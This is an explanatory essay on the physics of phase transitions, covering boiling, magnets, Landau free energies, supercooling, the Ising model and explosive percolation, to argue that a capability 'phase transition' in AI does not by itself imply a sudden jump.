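# Phase Transitions and Sudden Jumps in AI Capability: Why One Does Not Imply the Other

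## What counts as a phase transition and what counts as a jump

A phase transition is a material's change from one state to another at a definite value of some outside condition, usually temperature or pressure. Examples include water boiling and an iron magnet losing its magnetism in a furnace. Most of the theory, which is part of thermodynamics and statistical physics, was developed in the century after 1870. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, for sharp changes during training, and for a possible rapid rise from human-level AI to something far beyond it. Many of them use it to mean little more than "sudden". Physicists define it more narrowly, and only some of the transitions that meet their definition involve a jump.

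### Boiling water and a heated magnet

*Definitions of Terms Relating to Phase Transitions of the Solid State* (Clark, Hastie and colleagues, 1994), a glossary for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, defines a phase as a part of a material that is uniform in chemical composition and physical state. It defines a phase transition as a change in the nature or number of phases that results from a change in externally imposed conditions. The external condition being varied is the control parameter. For a pan of water on a stove, it is the temperature, with the air pressure fixed.

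Schwartz (2021), in *Lecture 9* of a Harvard course on statistical mechanics, defines a phase as a state whose properties vary smoothly with conditions such as temperature and pressure. This is a sharper test than uniformity alone, which would count steam at 150 °C and steam at 200 °C as two phases. As liquid water warms from 20 °C to 90 °C, its density falls smoothly by about three percent. Between 99.9 °C and 100.1 °C, at sea-level pressure, the density drops abruptly from about 958 kilograms per cubic metre to about 0.6, which marks the end of the liquid phase.

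Density distinguishes the phases in this example, and physicists call such a quantity the order parameter. For water, *Theories of Matter* (Kadanoff, 2010) uses the density minus its value at the critical point, the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapour stop being distinguishable. This difference is positive in the liquid and negative in the vapour. More often, the order parameter is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. The standard example is a magnet. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet, or spin. At low temperature, neighbouring spins line up, and their combined effect is the magnetisation. Heat disturbs this alignment. Above about 770 °C, iron's Curie temperature, the spins are no longer aligned on average, so the magnetisation is zero when there is no outside magnetic field.

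Unlike boiling, this transition is continuous. As the iron warms, its magnetisation shrinks, faster and faster near the end, until it reaches zero at the Curie temperature.

Free energy accounts for the difference. It combines a system's energy with its entropy (roughly, a measure of how many arrangements of the molecules are possible), and a system at a fixed temperature settles into the state with the lowest free energy. Water vapour has higher entropy than liquid water, so its free energy falls faster as the temperature rises. At 100 °C it drops below the liquid's, and the water changes from one state to a quite different one. In iron, the magnetisation with the lowest free energy moves gradually to zero as the temperature rises. In 1937 Lev Landau worked out how to derive such behaviour from the shape of the free energy.

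### Three curves

Boiling water and heated iron both have a point where the order parameter is non-analytic. A function is analytic at a point if a single power series, a sum of the form a + bx + cx² + …, describes it on both sides of that point. Someone who measured the curve precisely enough on one side could then calculate how it continues on the other. At a non-analytic point, this calculation fails. An experimenter who had measured iron only above 770 °C would have found zero magnetisation at every temperature, and would wrongly predict zero below 770 °C as well.

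Three invented curves show what can happen. Let x stand for the distance of the control parameter from some special value.

- One curve is 0 for negative x and 0.3 for positive x, with a gap between.
- Another is 0 for negative x and √x after that.
- The last is an S-shape, 1/(1 + e^(−1000x)), which climbs from 0 to 1.

The table gives the amount by which each curve rises across a window centred on x = 0, as the window narrows.

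| Window | Curve with a gap | Square-root curve | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9999 |
| −0.0001 to 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| −0.000001 to 0.000001 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The gap stays at 0.3 however narrow the window. The square-root curve has no gap, because its rise shrinks towards zero as the window narrows. But its average slope, the rise divided by the width of the window, goes from 5 to 50 to 500 and keeps growing without limit, so the curve is vertical where it leaves zero. For the S-curve, the average slopes are 50, 250 and 250. Its slope is large but finite, so under enough magnification the curve looks like an ordinary ramp.

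A phase transition is first-order if the order parameter has a gap, as in boiling. It is continuous if the order parameter has no gap but is still non-analytic, as in heated iron. In some continuous transitions, the order parameter leaves zero at a finite slope, forming a corner that is milder than the square-root curve. A change like the S-curve, which has no non-analytic point, is a crossover, not a phase transition. Most people shown the three graphs at ordinary scale would probably pick the S-curve as the most sudden. The word "jump" is best kept for a gap in the order parameter, whatever its size.

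*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) shows that the same simple magnet can undergo all three types of change. Below the Curie temperature, sweeping an outside magnetic field through zero makes the magnetisation reverse direction in a jump. Heating the magnet with no field makes the magnetisation fall continuously to zero. Heating it in a steady field makes the magnetisation decline smoothly without reaching zero, which is a crossover. The type of change depends on what is varied and what is held fixed, so a claim that something "undergoes a phase transition" is incomplete without the control parameter.

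Kadanoff points out that, strictly, no finite system has a phase transition. A finite system's free energy comes from a finite sum of smooth terms, so it is also smooth. Gaps and infinite slopes appear only in the thermodynamic limit, the idealisation of infinitely many parts. In a small magnet, the "jump" is a steep rise that gets steeper as the number of atoms grows. The water in a kettle has so many molecules that the difference between a steep rise and a true jump doesn't matter in practice.

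### Ehrenfest's orders and what replaced them

The idea that transitions come in different kinds goes back to a puzzle about helium. In 1932 Willem Keesom's group in Leiden found that the specific heat of liquid helium, the heat needed to warm it by a degree, seemed to jump at about 2.19 kelvin. The graph resembled the Greek letter λ, so their colleague Paul Ehrenfest suggested the name "lambda point". The change looked like a transition between two kinds of liquid helium, but Sauer (2016) recounts in *A Look Back at the Ehrenfest Classification* that it involved no change in volume and no latent heat, the heat that melting or boiling absorbs at constant temperature. Physicists at the time knew phase transitions almost entirely from melting, boiling and similar changes, which involve both.

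In a short 1933 paper, which Sauer translates, Ehrenfest sorted phase transitions by the derivatives of the free energy. The first derivative of a function is its slope, and the second is the rate at which the slope changes. When the free energy is written as a function of temperature and pressure, its first derivatives give the entropy and the volume, and its second derivatives give the specific heat, the thermal expansion and the compressibility. Ehrenfest defined the order of a transition as the order of the lowest derivative that has a gap in it.

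Boiling is first-order on this scheme. Water's free energy has a corner where the lines for liquid and vapour cross, so its slope jumps there. The size of the jump is the latent heat divided by the temperature, a little over 100 joules per kelvin per mole. Ehrenfest read the data at the lambda point as showing continuous entropy and volume but a jump in the specific heat, which made that transition second-order. The term "second-order transition" therefore originally meant a transition in which volume and entropy do not jump. Ehrenfest also allowed for crossovers, remarking that one might treat smooth "bumps" in the specific heat as "something like an unsharp phase transition".

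Eleven years later, in *Crystal Statistics. I. A Two-Dimensional Model with an Order-Disorder Transition* (1944), Lars Onsager exactly solved the two-dimensional Ising model, whose phase transition does not fit Ehrenfest's scheme. The Ising model is a simplified magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down, in which neighbours have lower energy when they agree. In Onsager's solution, the energy is a continuous function of temperature, so there is no latent heat and the transition is not first-order. It is not second-order in Ehrenfest's sense either, because the specific heat grows to infinity as the temperature approaches the critical value from either side, rather than stepping from one finite value to another.

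Experiments in the 1950s found a similar infinite-looking peak in helium at the lambda point, according to Jaeger's *The Ehrenfest Classification of Phase Transitions*, so Ehrenfest's scheme did not fit the transition he had devised it for. A later experiment in Earth orbit, where gravity does not blur the measurement, tracked helium's specific heat to within two billionths of a kelvin of the transition. *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity*, by Lipa, Nissen and colleagues, uses that experiment to put the exponent that describes the peak at −0.0127. An exponent of zero would fit the kind of infinity Onsager found, and a slightly negative one implies a finite peak with infinitely steep sides, but neither produces the gap in Ehrenfest's scheme.

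Brian Pippard extended the scheme in 1957 to cover such cases, but by the 1970s, according to Jaeger, physicists were increasingly using just two classes, first-order and continuous. Kadanoff's explanation is that continuous transitions come in too many varieties for a numbering like Ehrenfest's to work. "Second-order" is still used as a synonym for "continuous", and Clark and colleagues list "continuous transition" as another name for a second-order one.

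### The mistaken inference

The argument from phase transitions to sudden leaps in AI has three steps:

1. Some capability of AI systems undergoes a phase transition as models or their training grow.
2. Phase transitions are jumps.
3. So the capability will jump.

Step 2 is false because only some phase transitions are jumps. Heated iron is a counterexample, and Onsager's calculation proves another mathematically. These are not rare exceptions, since they belong to a whole class of continuous transitions that also includes the superfluid transition in helium. With step 2 corrected, the argument shows only that the capability may jump, which we could already accept without step 1.

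Many continuous phase transitions are steep right at the transition, though those where the curve only has a corner are not. Even an infinite slope does not imply a jump. The square-root curve is vertical at zero, yet it has risen only to 0.1 at x = 0.01 and does not reach 0.5 until x = 0.25. To infer a jump, one has to show that the transition is first-order, not just that it is a phase transition.

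Physicists and philosophers of physics are partly responsible for the confusion. Menon and Callender open their chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Physics* by calling phase transitions "abrupt changes in the macroscopic properties of a system". Kadanoff writes that all phase transitions involve sudden or precipitous changes, and a few lines later describes the changes at continuous ones as "more gentle than a discontinuous jump". Someone trained in the field reads "sudden" there as shorthand for non-analytic, but an outside reader has no reason to do so and could infer step 2 in good faith.

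### Three meanings of "sudden"

When someone calls a change sudden, they may mean that the quantity has a gap, that it changes steeply along the control parameter, or that the change takes little time. Classifying a transition as first-order or continuous establishes whether there is a gap. It also gives some information about steepness, but only close to the transition. It gives no information about time, because it describes equilibrium, the state in which a system ends up, and Kadanoff notes that the approach to equilibrium can be extremely fast or extremely slow.

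Boiling is slow, even though it has a gap: water and its vapour differ in density by a factor of about 1,600 at the boiling point. By Schwartz's figures, turning a mole of water into vapour takes about 44 kilojoules, while warming it from 0 °C to 100 °C takes 7.5. A kettle that brings ice-cold water to the boil in four minutes would therefore need more than twenty further minutes, at the same power, to boil dry. The electric current in a metal wire rises in proportion to the voltage, with no gap or steep stretch, but once the voltage is on, it can come close to its full value in a millionth of a billionth of a second, as Kadanoff mentions. The iron's magnetisation has an infinite slope at 770 °C, but will still take hours to fade if the furnace warms by one degree an hour.

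The same goes for AI, where the control parameter is often the amount of computation used in training. Suppose a test score climbs smoothly from 10 to 90 percent over a tenfold increase in training computation. If developers increase computation fourfold a year, in small steps, the climb takes about 20 months. If one developer makes the tenfold increase between one model and the next, users see the whole climb on the day of release.

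## First-order transitions, where the order parameter jumps

Water's density jumps at 100 °C because the free energies of liquid and vapour cross there, although each varies smoothly with temperature. Similarly, a shopper who always buys the cheaper of two brands switches completely when their prices cross, even if each price changes by only a penny a week.

### A jump made of smooth parts

A short formula of the kind Landau introduced is enough to produce such a switch. Let m be the order parameter, and let the free energy be

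f = a m²/2 − b m⁴/4 + c m⁶/6.

Here a is the control parameter, which falls as the temperature falls, while b and c are fixed positive numbers. When a is positive, the first term disfavours a small amount of order. The second term favours a larger amount, and the third keeps m from growing without limit. *Stochastic order parameter dynamics for phase coexistence in heat conduction* (Sasa, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula as its worked example of a first-order transition.

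The system settles where f is lowest, and at any low point the slope of f is zero:

m (a − b m² + c m⁴) = 0.

One solution is always m = 0, the disordered state, where f is also 0. Any other solution satisfies a = b m² − c m⁴. If a is between 0 and b²/(4c), two positive values of m do so. The larger is a second minimum, the ordered state, and the smaller is the top of the barrier between the two minima. (Negative m gives a mirror image.)

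The transition lies where the ordered state's free energy is also 0, so that the two minima are level. Setting f = 0 and dividing by m² gives a/2 − b m²/4 + c m⁴/6 = 0. Substituting b m² − c m⁴ for a leaves b m²/4 = c m⁴/3, and therefore

m² = 3b/(4c) and a = 3b²/(16c).

With b = c = 1, m jumps from 0 to 0.87 as a falls through 0.1875. The table shows the ordered state and the barrier at decreasing values of a. The disordered state always has m = 0 and f = 0.

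| a | m in the ordered state | f in the ordered state | f at the top of the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | no such state | – | – |
| 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.0116 | 0.0151 |
| 0.1875 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.0104 |
| 0.10 | 0.94 | −0.0360 | 0.0027 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.0833 | no barrier left |

Every quantity in the table changes smoothly through a = 0.1875. The ordered state's free energy passes through zero there, and its value of m was already 0.82 while it was still the higher of the two minima. The jump in m appears only when we select the lower minimum at each value of a. Hohenberg and Krekhov (2014), in *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns*, make the general point that minimisation turns a smooth free energy into one with a singularity. The argument also holds when m is not a property of matter, and some simple learning models have the same two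 competing minima.

The formula is approximate because it keeps only the first few terms of a power series in m. Such a series is most reliable when m is small, but at a first-order transition m starts from a finite value. Olmsted (2015), in *Lectures on Landau Theory of Phase Transitions*, therefore treats the series' results for first-order transitions as qualitative at best. The competition between minima is more trustworthy than the figure 0.87.

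A jump often comes from feedback, where some order makes further order easier. *Pressure Induced Quantum Phase Transitions* (Gehring, 2007) describes this feedback in magnetic metals such as manganese silicide. Squeezing the crystal lowers the temperature at which it becomes magnetic. When it becomes magnetic, it expands slightly, which raises that temperature again and strengthens the magnetism further. Under enough pressure, this feedback makes the magnetisation jump past all the weakly magnetised states, whereas iron's magnetisation changes continuously at its transition. Gehring's free energy differs from the sixth-power one but also has two minima with a barrier between them.

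### Metastability and hysteresis

So far we have assumed that the system is always in the lowest minimum, but in practice it may get stuck in the other one. Suppose we cool the model from a = 0.30, starting at m = 0. At a = 0.1875 the ordered state becomes the lower minimum, but a barrier 0.0104 high separates it from m = 0, and only a random fluctuation can carry the system over. If the fluctuations are too weak, the system stays at m = 0, now a metastable state, until the barrier disappears at a = 0. Then it drops into the ordered state, where m = 1.

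On heating, the ordered state survives past 0.1875 in the same way. Its m shrinks to 0.71 at a = 0.25, where the minimum merges with the top of the barrier and vanishes, and the system falls back to m = 0. Three jumps are therefore possible in one and the same model:

- from 0 to 1 at a = 0, on cooling without fluctuations;
- from 0.71 to 0 at a = 0.25, on heating without fluctuations;
- between 0 and 0.87 at a = 0.1875, if the system always reaches the lowest minimum.

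At a = 0.10, m can be 0 or 0.94, depending only on the system's history, which physicists call hysteresis. Hysteresis also occurs well outside magnetism. *Discontinuous buckling from cytoplasmic mechanics in vertex models of epithelia* (2026) applies the sixth-power formula to buckling sheets of cells, and the jump again comes earlier with fluctuations than without them.

Hysteresis is good evidence of a first-order transition, but it isn't proof. According to *Metastabilities across disorder-broadened first-order transitions*, hysteresis can also arise because a material's molecules rearrange too slowly to keep up with the temperature.

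How long a metastable state lasts depends on the height of the barrier relative to the strength of the fluctuations. Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, give diamond as the best-known example. Graphite has the lower free energy at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but the barrier is so high that diamond does not turn into graphite on any practical timescale.

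### Supercooled water

Ice melts close to 0 °C, but water often stays liquid below that temperature. In a control experiment for *An improved approach for measuring immersion freezing in large droplets*, researchers cooled 5-microlitre drops of purified water by one degree a minute, and none froze until about −28 °C. When warmed again, the drops melted between 0.5 °C and 1 °C, almost 30 degrees above the temperature at which they had started to freeze.

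The model's barrier doesn't quite describe these drops, because the model gives a single value of m to the whole sample. In the model, a whole drop would have to freeze at once, which is extremely unlikely. In real water, a few molecules happen to form ice, and the rest freeze if this seed is large enough. Physicists call the formation of such a seed nucleation.

Below 0 °C, turning water into ice lowers the free energy in proportion to the volume of the ice, but the surface between ice and water adds free energy in proportion to its area. Area matters more for a small seed of ice, so seeds below a critical radius tend to melt and larger ones tend to grow. The free energy needed to reach the critical radius is the barrier to nucleation. The review *Supercooling preservation technology in food and biological samples* explains that colder water has a smaller critical radius and a lower barrier,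 and that the rate of nucleation depends exponentially on the barrier divided by the thermal energy.

This exponential makes the nucleation rate very sensitive to temperature. In the simplest version of the theory, doubling the number of degrees below freezing cuts the barrier to a quarter. Suppose the barrier were 80 times the thermal energy at −10 °C, and therefore about 20 times at −20 °C. The nucleation rate would rise by a factor of e⁶⁰, or roughly 10²⁶. Within a few degrees, the water would go from practically never freezing to freezing almost at once. An observer could easily mistake this for a sharp freezing point far below zero.

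There is no such point. The expected wait also depends on the volume of water, since a seed can form anywhere in it, and on any dirt or rough surface that helps ice to form. Very small drops with nothing to help them freeze at about −38 °C on laboratory timescales, according to *The study of atmospheric ice-nucleating particles via microfluidically generated droplets*. Drops of 2 cubic millimetres usually freeze above −23 °C because of the surfaces they touch. *Ice nucleation triggered by negative pressure* describes how a bottle of supercooled water may freeze when someone knocks it on a table. Huang, Yarmush and Usta (2018), in *Long-term deep-supercooling of large-volume water*, kept up to 100 millilitres of water supercooled, at temperatures down to −20 °C, for as long as 100 days by covering it with oil, which removes the surface between water and air where ice readily forms. Herbert,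 Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Sensitivity of liquid clouds to homogenous freezing parameterizations*, advise against using a threshold temperature in cloud models for homogeneous freezing, which happens without the help of a foreign surface.

Once a seed forms, the first part of the freezing is quick. *Anti‐Icing Organogel Enables Quasi‐Homogeneous Supercooling Preservation of Mouse Hearts* detected nucleation in its larger samples by a sudden rise in temperature to 0 °C, which occurs because freezing releases heat. That heat also slows the rest of the freezing. Warming a kilogram of water from −20 °C to 0 °C takes about 84 kilojoules, and freezing a kilogram releases about 334. So once roughly a quarter of the water has frozen, the whole sample is at 0 °C, and the rest freezes only as fast as the surroundings carry heat away. A single transition can thus include months of waiting, followed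 by rapid freezing and then slow freezing.

### Latent heat and the kettle

Every first-order transition of this kind involves latent heat. In the model, the slope of the equilibrium free energy with respect to a is 0 while the system is disordered and m²/2 once it is ordered, so it jumps from 0 to 0.375 at the transition. This jump in slope means that the entropy also jumps, which gives rise to a latent heat, as in boiling water.

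The material must absorb or give up this heat to finish changing, and the two phases coexist until it does. Sasa and colleagues plot the equilibrium temperature of such a system against its energy. The curve rises, runs flat at the transition temperature, and then rises again. Along the flat stretch, each part of the material is either ordered or disordered, and adding energy moves the boundary between the two phases.

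A 2-kilowatt kettle brings a kilogram of water from 20 °C to 100 °C in about 3 minutes and needs about 19 more to boil it all away. If a light piston trapped the steam and kept the pressure constant, the contents would expand from about 1 litre to about 1,670 litres.

The water's volume has an enormous jump at 100 °C when plotted against temperature. Plotted against the heat supplied, it rises continuously in a straight line with a corner at each end. Plotted against time, it rises the same way, at about 89 litres a minute, and a weaker heating element would make the line less steep. All three graphs describe the same first-order transition, but only the one against temperature has a jump, so anyone who predicts a jump has to say which quantity they are plotting against.

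### Weakly first-order transitions

The jump at a first-order transition can be large or small. If b in the formula is 0.01 instead of 1, and c stays at 1, the transition moves to a = 0.00001875 and the jump in m shrinks from 0.87 to 0.087. The other features that mark the transition as first-order shrink even more. The entropy jump falls by a factor of 100, the range of a in which metastable states exist by a factor of 10,000, and the barrier by a factor of a million.

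After the jump, m keeps growing smoothly. It reaches 0.32 by a = −0.01, and only about a quarter of that comes from the jump. On a graph of ordinary scale, the curve would look much like one that rises steeply from zero with no gap. At b = 0 the gap disappears, and the transition is continuous if the fourth-power term is positive.

Physicists call a transition near this limit weakly first-order. According to *Volume Effect in the Landau Theory of Martensitic Phase Transitions*, which concerns crystals that change shape as they cool, an experimenter can detect the jump only if it is larger than the order parameter's ordinary fluctuations. Otherwise the transition will look continuous.

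The textbook example is the liquid crystal, a fluid of rod-shaped molecules. In its nematic phase, the rods tend to point in the same direction. When heated, it becomes an isotropic liquid, in which they point equally in all directions. The order parameter m measures the alignment, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect. The states m and −m are physically different, since a negative value means the rods lie in a plane instead of along a line. As Olmsted explains, the free energy can therefore contain a term in m³, which makes the transition first-order even without a sixth-power term.

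The appendix to *Cellular solid behaviour of liquid crystal colloids. 1. Phase separation and morphology* gives typical figures. The order parameter jumps by about 0.4, the isotropic liquid can be supercooled by about one degree at most, and the latent heat of 5CB, a common laboratory liquid crystal, is about 1 joule per gram. Melting ice takes 334 joules per gram. The limit to supercooling may be tighter, since *Nonperturbative Renormalization Group for the Landau-de Gennes Model* (2018) puts it at about 0.1 percent of the absolute temperature, or about 0.3 degrees near room temperature. The transition is called "weak" because its latent heat is small and it is close to continuous, even though a jump of 0.4 is sizeable on a scale from 0 to 1.

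Disorder can remove even this jump. Nematic elastomers, which are rubbers made from liquid-crystal molecules, don't show it. Petridis and Terentjev, in *Nematic-Isotropic Transition with Quenched Disorder*, attribute its absence to the chemical links that hold the rubber together, which pull nearby molecules in random directions. In their calculation, weak disorder of this kind reduces the jump, and strong disorder makes the transition continuous.

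### How much the label predicts

In a first-order transition, the order parameter's equilibrium value jumps. The jump can be large or small, so b = 1 and b = 0.01 both count as first-order. The change may also come late, because a system can stay in a metastable state for a second or for millions of years after passing the transition point. How fast the change then happens depends on outside conditions, such as the power of the kettle when water boils.

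Measurements made before the transition may not show whether m will jump or by how much. While m is still 0, a researcher can apply a weak external field and measure how strongly m responds. The response is proportional to 1/a, so a few measurements at different temperatures show where a will reach zero. Researchers do this with liquid crystals by scattering light from the isotropic liquid. But b and c don't affect the response to a weak field, so the same measurements are compatible with a jump of 0.87, a jump of 0.087, or a continuous transition with no jump.

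The system also shows no sign of passing the transition point. Hagstrom and Levin note that the minimum it occupies keeps its shape there, so the system's fluctuations and its recovery from small disturbances look normal. The depth of the other minimum has changed, but the system has not yet been there.

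## Continuous transitions, where it changes steeply but does not jump

If the fourth-power term in the free energy is positive instead of negative, the competing minimum disappears, and with it the barrier and the jump. The sixth-power term is then unnecessary, and the free energy can be as simple as

f = a m²/2 + u m⁴/4,

where u is a fixed positive number and a, as before, falls as the temperature falls.

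### A square root from a smooth formula

The slope of f is zero where m (a + u m²) = 0. When a is positive, the bracket cannot be zero, so the only solution is m = 0. When a is negative, m = 0 is the top of a hump, and the minimum lies at

m = √(−a/u),

with a mirror image at negative m. As a falls through zero, the single minimum flattens and then splits into two, which move apart. The table gives some values for u = 1.

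| a | m | Average slope between a = 0 and this point |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| −0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |

This is the square-root curve from the first section, with an infinite slope at a = 0 but no gap.

The model never has an ordered and a disordered minimum at the same time, so it has no supercooling and no hysteresis when a changes. It also has no latent heat, because the slope of the equilibrium free energy with respect to a is continuous. That slope is m²/2, as in the first-order model, but here it rises from zero as −a/(2u) below the transition. The slope's rate of change does jump at the transition, although the order parameter does not. Hohenberg and Krekhov derive the resulting step in the specific heat, which makes the transition second-order in Ehrenfest's original sense.

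### What becomes infinite

Suppose a weak outside field h adds a term −hm to the free energy. The susceptibility is the change in m per unit of field. It equals 1/a above the transition and 1/(−2a) below, so it grows without limit as a approaches 0 from either side. At a = 0, m is the cube root of h/u. With u = 1, a field of one millionth produces an m of 0.01, which is 10,000 times the field.

The correlation length, which is the distance over which the spins in a magnet influence one another, also diverges. Duminil-Copin (2022), in *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice*, explains that a patch of the magnet much smaller than the correlation length looks as it would at the critical temperature, while a much larger patch looks clearly different. In Landau's theory the correlation length is proportional to 1/√a, so moving from 1 percent to 0.01 percent above the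 critical temperature multiplies the correlation length by 10 and the susceptibility by 100.

These infinities are probably a large part of why people call continuous transitions dramatic. Some of the effects are visible to the naked eye. For example, a clear fluid turns milky near its critical point because patches of higher and lower density grow to about the wavelength of light and scatter it. But the quantities that diverge are responses and distances, not the order parameter, which is zero at the critical point.

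The system also responds most slowly near the transition, where m changes most steeply with a. In the simplest model of its motion, m changes at a rate proportional to the slope of f, and near the transition f is almost flat around its minimum. Hohenberg and Krekhov call the result critical slowing down. In units where the constant of proportionality is 1, a small disturbance takes a time of about 2 to fade at a = −0.25 and about 5,000 at a = −0.0001.

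The response also grows as 1/a in the first-order model, so a growing response doesn't show that a transition will be continuous. By the time m jumps, the response has reached only about 5 with b = c = 1, but about 53,000 with b = 0.01. An experimenter could easily mistake the larger value for the start of a divergence.

### The exponent β

Near a continuous transition, the order parameter usually follows a power law, in proportion to the distance from the transition raised to some power β. This β is one of several critical exponents, which describe how different quantities vanish or diverge. In Landau's model, β = 1/2. The smaller β is, the more of the growth happens right next to the transition.

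Real magnets don't have Landau's value of β. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024), one of the most precise calculations of the three-dimensional Ising model's critical behaviour, puts tight bounds on two other exponents, which together imply β ≈ 0.3264. For the two-dimensional model, β is exactly 1/8. Going ten times closer to the transition divides the order parameter by 3.2 in Landau's model, by 2.1 in the three-dimensional Ising model and by only 1.3 in the two-dimensional one.

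Landau's value is wrong for these magnets because his formula uses a single value of m for the whole sample. Near the transition, m fluctuates in patches of every size up to the correlation length, and according to Hohenberg and Krekhov, Landau's approximation fails in fewer than four dimensions. The formula still correctly predicts that m does not jump.

The exponent depends on only a few properties. Duminil-Copin lists the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the spins and, for long-range interactions, how quickly they weaken with distance. Kadanoff's 1966 argument for this replaces each block of neighbouring spins with a single spin that points the way most of them do, then repeats the process. Repeating it removes the details of the original material, so different materials end up with the same large-scale behaviour.

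Water at its critical point therefore has the same β as a three-dimensional Ising magnet. As the pressure rises, water boils at a higher temperature and the jump in density between liquid and vapour shrinks continuously, reaching zero at about 374 °C.

### A continuous change that looks like a jump

The two-dimensional Ising magnet has an exact formula for its magnetisation. Onsager announced it without proof, and *Professor C. N. Yang and Statistical Mechanics* (2010) recounts that Yang needed almost six months of work, off and on, to derive it. He published the derivation in 1952. As a share of its maximum, the magnetisation below the critical temperature is

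m = (1 − 1/sinh⁴(2/T))^(1/8).

Here T is the temperature in units set by the strength of the coupling between neighbours, and sinh x is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. The magnetisation reaches zero when sinh(2/T) = 1, so the critical temperature is about 2.269.

At 1 percent below that temperature, 2/T is 0.8903 and its sinh is 1.0126. The fourth power of the sinh is 1.0515, and one minus the reciprocal of that is 0.049. The eighth root of 0.049 is 0.69, so the magnet already has 69 percent of its maximum magnetisation.

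| Distance below the critical temperature | Magnetisation, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 52% |
| 0.01% | 39% |
| 0.0001% | 22% |

The eighth root accounts for these high values. Near the transition, the temperature has to get 2⁸ = 256 times closer to the transition for the magnetisation to halve. If such a magnet had iron's Curie temperature, it would lose the last 69 percent of its full magnetisation within about 10 degrees, and would still have 22 percent a thousandth of a degree below the transition. An experimenter who took a reading every 10 degrees would record 69 percent and then zero, and might well report a jump.

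In the weakly first-order transition of the previous section, where b = 0.01, m jumps from 0 to 0.087. The two-dimensional magnet's magnetisation has no jump, but it stays above 0.087 until the temperature is within a billionth of its critical value. On most graphs, this continuous transition would look far more abrupt than the real jump, although the comparison is loose because the two models' control parameters are in different units.

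### The largest cluster in a random network

Continuous transitions need not be steep. For example, suppose randomly chosen pairs from a large number of nodes are linked until each node has c links on average. The nodes form clusters, within which links connect every node to every other, directly or through other nodes. S is the share of all nodes in the largest cluster.

A node is outside the largest cluster only if none of its links leads there. Each link leads there with probability S, and a node has c links on average, so in a very large network the chance that none does is e^(−cS). This chance must equal the share of nodes outside the cluster, so

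S = 1 − e^(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation, and it is the only solution up to c = 1. Above c = 1 there is also a positive solution, which gives the actual size of the largest cluster.

| Average links per node, c | Share in the largest cluster, S |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 |

Connectivity in this network has a critical point at c = 1, where the average cluster size diverges. Below the threshold, a randomly chosen node belongs to a cluster of 1/(1 − c) nodes on average, which is 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. But the largest cluster's share of the nodes, S, grows continuously from zero. The exponent β is 1, so the curve has a corner instead of an infinite slope, and just above the threshold S rises by about 0.02 for each increase of 0.01 in c. In 1987, Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg had this kind of threshold in mind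 when they predicted sudden phase transitions in AI systems.

### Explosive percolation

A small change to the rule for adding links makes the same transition look like a jump. At each step, the new rule picks two possible links at random, multiplies the sizes of the two clusters each link would join, and adds only the link with the smaller product. This slows the growth of large clusters, so the network builds up many medium-sized clusters, which then merge quickly.

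In 2009 Dimitris Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Joel Spencer presented what they called "conclusive numerical evidence" that the largest cluster's share jumps under this rule. In their simulations of a network of n nodes, the cluster seemed to grow from at most √n nodes to at least n/2 while the process added no more than 2n^(2/3) links. In a network of a million nodes, the cluster would grow from 1,000 to 500,000 nodes within 20,000 links. Researchers called the phenomenon explosive percolation.

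The explosive percolation transition is steep but continuous. In *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010) studied a similar rule that holds back large clusters even more strongly. Even with two billion nodes, their simulation still seemed to show a gap. The data fitted a continuous power law well, but could not exclude a gap of up to 0.05. They then numerically solved equations for an infinite network and found an exponent of β ≈ 0.0555, or about 1/18. With an exponent that small, the largest cluster in a network of 10¹⁸ nodes would already hold about 0.1 of the nodes one link past the threshold. Nobody could distinguish such a curve from a jump by simulation, so they turned to an analytical argument.

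Riordan and Warnke (2011) gave the proof in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*. They thought the earlier argument reached the right conclusion but was far from a proof, partly because it assumed that the transition was continuous. Too few links are added during a jump to join a great many small clusters, so just before it, a sizeable share of the nodes would have to be in clusters that were already large, though none contained a fixed share of the network. But the rule draws its nodes at random. Once many nodes are in large clusters, it often draws only nodes from such clusters, and then has to join two of them. The larger the clusters, the fewer there are and the sooner they merge into a giant one, so the process cannot build up enough of them for a jump.

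The theorem covers every rule that draws a fixed number of random nodes at each step and must add a link among them when they are all in different clusters. It doesn't cover every way of building a network, and *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) notes that real jumps are possible in models that depart far enough from the classical random graph. A theorist who wants to predict a jump therefore has to check which rule applies, since neither the word "explosive" nor a vertical-looking graph shows that a transition is discontinuous.

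### Helium films, where one quantity jumps and another is smooth

In very thin films of liquid helium, whether the transition has a jump depends on which quantity one measures. Below a certain temperature, part of the helium becomes superfluid, meaning it flows without friction. Nelson's *Defects in Superfluids, Superconductors and Membranes* describes how experimenters measure this part by putting the film on an oscillating surface. The superfluid does not follow the motion, so the film seems lighter than it should. When they warm the film, the superfluid density drops to zero in a jump, whereas in bulk helium it shrinks to zero continuously.

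J. Michael Kosterlitz and David Thouless, and independently Vadim Berezinskii, explained this using whirlpools, or vortices. A superfluid film is like a sheet of compass needles, each pointing in some direction in the plane. Neighbouring needles tend to point the same way, and the film's stiffness, which is proportional to the superfluid density, is the free energy needed to twist them relative to one another. A vortex is a point around which the needles turn through a full circle.

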